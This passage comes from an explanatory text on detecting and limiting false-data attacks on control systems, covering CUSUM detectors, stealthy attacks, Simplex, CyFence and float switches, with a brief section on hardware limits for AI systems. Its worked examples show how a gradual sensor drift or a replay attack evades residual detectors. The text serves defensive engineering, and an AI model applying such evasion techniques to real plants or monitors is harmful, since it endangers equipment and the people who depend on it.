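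Voting costs two more sensors and their wiring, and it works only while fewer than half the sensors are false. How much it helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong on a given day. If the faults are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong with a probability of

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about 3 in a million. But if 1% of faults have a cause that affects all three sensors, such as a wrong calibration procedure, the probability of a shared fault is $0.01 \times 0.001$, or 10 in a million. Shared faults then defeat the vote more than three times as often as coincidences do. With five sensors, three would have to fail together by coincidence, which is about 300 times less likely, but the shared faults would remain.

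An attacker can create a shared fault deliberately. A tone that disturbs one gyroscope will probably disturb another of the same model beside it. Sensors that work on different principles are harder to fool together, which is why drone B's magnetometer kept it in the air. The drone in Laddaga and colleagues' example compares its GPS position with the one from its radio beacons, and its designers treat a large disagreement as a fault, but the disagreement does not show which position is false. Both receivers also send their readings over the same local network, so an attacker on that network could change both to match.

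### Detectors that compare readings with a model

A model-based detector predicts each reading from the physics of the equipment and checks the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. For the tank, the prediction can be the previous reading plus 0.05 m if the inlet was open, or the same as the previous reading if it was shut.

The simplest test sets off an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, also catches smaller errors that persist. It keeps a running total $S$ and updates it with each new residual $r$:

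$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + |r| - b)$$

An alarm sounds when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The allowance $b$ offsets ordinary measurement errors, so $S$ stays near zero in normal operation. Taking the maximum with zero stops $S$ from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which could hide a later error.

Suppose the detector samples the tank every second, with $b = 0.05$ m and $\tau = 0.5$ m. A persistent residual of 0.15 m adds 0.1 m to $S$ each second, so the alarm sounds at the sixth sample. A test that compared each residual separately with the same threshold would never raise an alarm.

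If the sensor suddenly reads 5 m low, $S$ jumps to $5 - 0.05 = 4.95$ m and the alarm sounds at once. It may sound only once, because the usual version of the detector resets $S$ to zero after an alarm, and the later readings rise normally from 1 m, so they match the predictions. The tank will still overflow in 80 seconds unless someone acts on that alarm.

Now suppose the true level is just under 6 m, with the inlet open, and an attacker makes the sensor's error grow by 0.05 m per sample. The true level rises by 0.05 m each second, so the reading stays where it was. The detector predicts a rise of 0.05 m and finds none:

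$$|r| - b = 0.05 - 0.05 = 0$$

$S$ stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. The controller keeps the inlet open because the reading is still below 6 m, and the tank overflows after about 80 samples. The slow false rise of 0.001 m per second in the earlier example would also go undetected because its residual is only 0.049 m.

A smaller allowance delays this attack but does not prevent it. The attacker can add up to $b$ to the error at every sample. The controller holds the false reading near 6 m, so the tank overflows when the error reaches 4 m. With $b = 0.01$ m this takes 400 seconds, or 350 if the attacker starts with the extra half metre that the threshold permits. But if the sensor's ordinary errors average 0.03 m, a detector with $b = 0.01$ m would give constant false alarms.

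The drift succeeds because each prediction starts from the previous false reading. The detector could instead predict every level by adding the expected inflow to one trusted starting level. It would then catch the drift at the sixth sample, but it would also give a false alarm after 82 seconds of filling if the real inflow were 2% higher than the model assumed. Practical detectors therefore keep correcting their predictions with new readings, which can let an attacker avoid detection by falsifying the readings gradually.

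### The damage an undetected attacker can do

Researchers usually score a detector by the percentage of attacks it catches. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) argues that this score is useless against an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold. Such an attacker can choose false data that never sets off the alarm, so the detection rate is zero at any threshold. The paper proposes measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the equipment in a given time, and comparing that with the average time between false alarms.

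One test used a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. One stage of the plant adds acid to the water when its pH is too high, but a pH below 5 would damage the plant's membranes and pipes. The plant's network did not authenticate messages, so the researchers could insert a device that altered readings and commands in transit.

In one simple attack, the team reported a falsely high pH so that the acid pump kept running, and both a single-residual test and a CUSUM detector raised an alarm. In another, the team kept the pump running while reporting that it was off, and only the CUSUM detector raised an alarm.

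The results changed when the attacker tailored the false data to the detector. When the detector used a linear model of the plant, the attacker could push the pH below 5 undetected in less than three minutes. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. Urbina and colleagues concluded that none of their detectors could keep the pH above 5 if the attacker had enough time.

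In another stage, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller shut the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the rim was at 1.1 m, so the attacker needed to hide 0.3 m of water. The single-residual test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it gave many false alarms. A CUSUM detector prevented a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. However, each attack ended when the reported level reached 0.8 m, so the experiment did not cover an attacker who carried the error over into later fillings.

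With a single-residual test, the attacker can add the whole threshold $\tau$ to the error at every sample, which is 0.5 m with the earlier numbers. CUSUM does better because the attacker can use up the threshold only once and can then add only $b$ per sample, or 0.05 m. Yet most of the earlier papers that Urbina and colleagues reviewed used single-residual tests.

They also studied recorded traffic from a working American water utility with more than 100 controllers. A model that predicted one signal from a related one restricted the attacker more than a model of each signal alone, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

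In simulations of a power grid, controllers with an integral term, which keeps increasing the correction for as long as an error lasts, gradually cancelled the effect of an undetected attack on an actuator. The temporary disturbance could still be large. The integral term gave no lasting benefit against false sensor readings, because the controller corrects towards the false value.

An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep the residual at zero while driving the equipment anywhere. For power grids, *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that the weakness Liu and colleagues found affects residual tests in general, including those that learn the grid's physics from data. It also shows that an attacker can learn from past measurements to produce physically consistent false readings, without knowing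 the details of the grid.

### Newer tests of detectors

Recent detectors often use machine learning, and they too perform worse against attackers who adapt. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports tests of one detector on a standard 14-bus grid, using false data of the form $a = Hc$, which leaves the ordinary residual unchanged. The detector scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. When an attacker shaped the false data to evade it, the score fell to 0.33.

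A hardened version resisted evasion better, but at one setting it gave a false alarm for 9.1% of normal periods. At that rate, a detector that made a decision every 30 seconds would give about 260 false alarms a day.

Blakely tested 11 detectors on the altered recordings from the sodium loop. He limited false alarms to 0.1% of normal samples, or about three a day at one decision every 30 seconds, which a control room could tolerate. He also made seven of the nine alterations to data from a widely used chemical plant simulator. In the table, "classical" detectors apply established statistical methods and "neural" ones use trained networks. The figures are the percentage of altered samples that the best detector of each type flagged at the second severity level.

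| Alteration | Classical, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, real plant | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Small changes imitating an operator | 100% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 100% | 1% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

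The classical detectors, which are older and cheaper, did well on the real plant. But none of the detectors flagged replayed readings, which Stuxnet used. Replayed readings were genuine when the plant produced them, so a detector that checks only whether readings look normal has little basis for flagging them.

Blakely warns that a plant's detectors should not all measure the same thing. One of his detectors measures only how quickly readings change. It missed constant offsets, and it rated a sensor stuck at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a stuck sensor's readings have no noise. Detectors that measure the values themselves caught the stuck sensor easily.

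These results probably overstate how well the detectors would work against a determined attacker. Blakely's alterations did not adapt to the detectors, he set the alarm thresholds on data the detectors had trained on, and the plant was almost always running steadily. Detection was poorer in older attack records. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues of 36 attacks on the water treatment plant that Urbina and colleagues used. Rules derived from the plant's physics flagged only 13 to 16 of them. The missed attacks included some on stages without enough meters and some that stayed within normal variation.

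Even a correct alarm doesn't operate the valve. Someone has to notice the alarm, believe it and act in time, and false alarms make this harder. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* describes "hidden" attacks, which set off alarms exactly as often as normal operation does, so an operator who counted alarms would find nothing unusual. These attacks require perfect knowledge of the system and access to every sensor.

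### A float switch on the tank

An output limit works even if nobody detects the attack. Suppose the owner of the tank fits a float switch at 9 m and wires it into the power supply of the inlet valve, which closes when it loses power. When the main sensor reads 5 m low, the controller opens the inlet at a true level of 6 m, as before. The water takes $3/0.05 = 60$ seconds to reach the float, which cuts the power and shuts the valve. The main sensor still reads 4 m and the controller still commands the valve to open, but the valve can't open without power.

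The slow drift, a forged command and a changed threshold all end in the same way. The float switch is an independent limit, a device that is separate from the main controller and blocks outputs beyond a set bound. It requires a switch and some wiring, and the owner loses the use of the tank's top metre. Mounting the float at 9.9 m would recover most of that metre but leave only two seconds for the valve to close.

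The switch does not protect against every effect of a false reading. If the sensor sticks at a reading of 8 m, the controller keeps the inlet shut while people draw water, and the tank runs dry. Preventing this would require another float near the bottom and a way to act on it, such as a second supply. An attacker can also cause trouble within the limit by repeatedly filling the tank to 9 m.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware limits of this kind on the speed, force and reach of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. The limits would hold whatever the software did. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which responds to current rather than to software and so cannot be "convinced" or "tricked". Young argues for a research programme but does not test one. Young is right that no message can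 change how such a device responds, but someone could still disable it physically, for example by tying down the float in a float switch.

### Simplex

Some equipment needs more than an on-off switch to stay safe. A drone cannot simply cut its motors, for example. The Simplex design puts a simple controller in place of the switch. As Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, describe it, the design has three parts:

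- A complex controller runs the equipment in normal operation. It performs well, but nobody has been able to verify it fully.
- A safety controller does only what is necessary to keep the equipment safe, and is simple enough to verify.
- A decision module watches the state of the equipment and hands control to the safety controller before the equipment reaches a dangerous state.

The timing of this handover is critical, because the safety controller must still have time to recover. Suppose the decision module checks the tank once a second, the valve takes two seconds to close, and the level reading may be 0.1 m too low. The module must then switch at a reading no higher than

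$$10 - 0.05 \times (1 + 2) - 0.1 = 9.75 \text{ m}.$$

As long as these assumptions hold, the complex controller can run any code without causing a flood. Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

Mohan and colleagues adapted it to protect against malware. In their 2012 prototype, a PC ran the complex controller, which balanced an upright rod on a moving cart. The safety controller and decision module were on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. They assumed that an attacker might gain full administrator control of the PC but could never alter the FPGA.

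The FPGA also timed the PC's program. A normal calculation took between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds, and the FPGA took control if one lasted less than 4.6 or more than 5.7. To imitate malicious code, the team added a loop of arithmetic to the program, and even a single pass through the loop made the calculation too long. The timing check could detect an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds. Detecting one by watching only the rod and cart took about 100 milliseconds when the PC tried to topple the rod as fast as possible (a table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds). Each extra message to the FPGA took the PC only 0.05 microseconds.

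This timing check is well suited to finding added code, but immutable firmware already makes code difficult to add. The check is much less useful against false input, because a program can take just as long to process a false angle as a true one. In the prototype, all the sensor readings passed through one small microcontroller to the FPGA, which shared them with the PC. An attacker who falsified the readings at the microcontroller would have misled the complex controller, the safety controller and the decision module together.

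### CyFence

A separate chip adds cost, so *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts the check on the same chip as the controller. The check runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose code and memory the rest of the software cannot change. The protected code receives the sensor readings first, passes them to the ordinary controller and then checks the result.

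The check uses the fact that a stable controller brings its equipment towards the target, or setpoint, at a predictable rate. Longari and colleagues calculate limits that close in on the setpoint over time:

$$\text{limits}(t) = \text{setpoint} \pm e^{-\omega_n \xi t}$$

Here $\omega_n$ describes how quickly the system responds and $\xi$ how strongly it damps oscillations. If the controlled quantity goes outside these limits or the controller misses its deadline, the protected code starts a recovery procedure.

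A test of CyFence simulated a car's anti-lock brakes, which are designed to hold wheel slip at 0.12. The attacker changed this setpoint while the car braked from 35 to 5 metres per second. When CyFence detected the change, it switched to a second, unmodified controller.

| Setpoint | Braking distance without CyFence | Detection time | Braking distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (normal) | 62.87 m | – | 62.87 m |
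| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 0.88 s | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 0.29 s | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 0.18 s | 63.87 m |

The most damaging attack was also the quickest to detect, and CyFence cut the distance it added from 27.81 m to 0.99 m. On a real processor board, the check and the switches into and out of the protected area took 502 microseconds, or 27 with a precalculated table. The brake controller has 5,000 microseconds for each cycle, so these steps take up about 10% of the cycle, or 0.5% with the table.

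These results matter for immutable firmware because the setpoint is data, so an attacker who exploited a suitable memory flaw could change it even in a brake controller whose code is in ROM. A check like CyFence would limit the damage. But the braking distances come from a simulation, and Longari and colleagues assume that readings arriving over the car's network are true. The controller calculates the slip from the speeds of the car and its wheels. If someone falsified a wheel speed with a magnetic device, as Shoukry and colleagues did, the controller and the check would both use the wrong slip.

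An attacker can also stay within the limits. Longari and colleagues consider this harmless because the brakes still work properly, as they very nearly did with a setpoint of 0.1. That is reasonable for brakes, where the limits describe good performance, but it would be less reassuring for a machine that small errors damage over months.

### When an independent limit fails

An independent limit protects the system only if the reading it depends on is correct. If the tank's decision module used the main level sensor instead of a float, it would read 5 m when the water reached the rim. Its switching point is 9.75 m, so it would give no protection, even though its code is separate. The limit needs its own sensor, preferably one with its own wiring that works on a different principle. The sensor also needs regular testing, because a float stuck in the down position gives the same signal as a working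 float that the water has not yet lifted.

A limit that acts on a false reading can itself cause an accident, as the protective functions on the Qantas A330 and the 737 MAX did. Moving those functions to a separate computer would not have helped if that computer had received the same false angle of attack.

The tank has an obvious safe action, shutting the inlet, but many systems have none. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a pacemaker cannot stop pacing a patient who depends on it, and disconnecting a power station to protect it may overload others. The safety controller must then keep the system running, so the controller is more complicated and harder to verify, and it needs true readings for as long as it is in charge. Longari and colleagues accept that recovery depends heavily on the system. They suggest stopping the car for a braking system and shutting down for cooperating robots.

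False alarms also become dangerous once a limit acts automatically. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which, when a controller detected a possible attack, it stopped using its sensor readings and estimated the state of the plant from its own commands. The designers had to make sure that this response would never drive the plant into an unsafe state after a false alarm. An attacker may even want to trigger the limit, since the purpose of an attack can be to shut down a factory.

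Simplex also protects only against dangers that the designer has specified in advance, as Mohan and colleagues acknowledge. They give the normal range for the motors that Stuxnet attacked as 807 to 1,210 Hz, so a limit on frequency would have blocked the command for 1,410 Hz. It would also have blocked the command for 2 Hz, but motors pass through low frequencies when they start and stop, so the limit would have to allow for that. If nobody had thought of frequency as a danger, Simplex would have let both commands through.

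Young argues that for a concept such as "harm" no specification can ever be complete. If $O$ is the correct judgement in each case and $I$ is the specification, the claim is

$$I(O; I) < H(O),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the correct judgement and $I(O; I)$ is how much of it the specification removes. The standard mathematics allows the two sides to be equal, which happens when the specification settles every case. The strict inequality therefore rests on Young's premise that some of the meaning of "harm" always lies outside the specification. This is plausible for a household robot or an assistant that sends emails. It doesn't apply to the tank, where the unsafe states are simply those with the water above 10 m.

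### Whether to make the limit immutable

A small, independent component that limits a system's output may be a better candidate for immutable code than the main controller. It does one job, so engineers have a realistic chance of verifying it before they fix it in place, and most improvements to the product will go into the main controller. Its inputs are also simple. A decision module that reads a few numbers in a fixed format gives an attacker much less to exploit than a boot ROM that handles USB.

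The designers of both systems lean towards protection that cannot be altered. Mohan and colleagues say that nobody should be able to reconfigure the FPGA while the system is running, and suggest using a chip with fixed circuits to enforce this. Longari and colleagues keep the ordinary controller out of the protected area partly because it may need updates, and any procedure for changing protected memory would give attackers another way in. The Triton attack is the clearest example of the risk, because the attackers altered the firmware of the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down.

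However, a limit can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the equipment changes. Suppose the tank's owner installs a larger inlet that raises the water by 0.2 m per second. During the three seconds it takes to check the level and close the valve, the water now rises 0.6 m instead of 0.15 m. The decision module should now switch at 9.3 m, but the value in its ROM is still 9.75 m, so the tank can overflow even though the module works as designed. A limit can also be too strict. If it keeps interrupting normal work and nobody can adjust it, the staff may bypass it.

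It is sensible to fix the logic and let people adjust the limit only by hand. The code that compares the level with the limit rarely needs to change, while the limit depends on the valve, the tank and how people use them. The owner of a float switch has to move it with a spanner, so nobody can move it over a network. For an electronic limit, a set of switches inside a locked cabinet could do the same job. Losing remote adjustment may be unacceptable for thousands of scattered devices. The approach also depends on people looking after the lock, and the Saudi plant did not look after the key switches on its safety controllers well enough.
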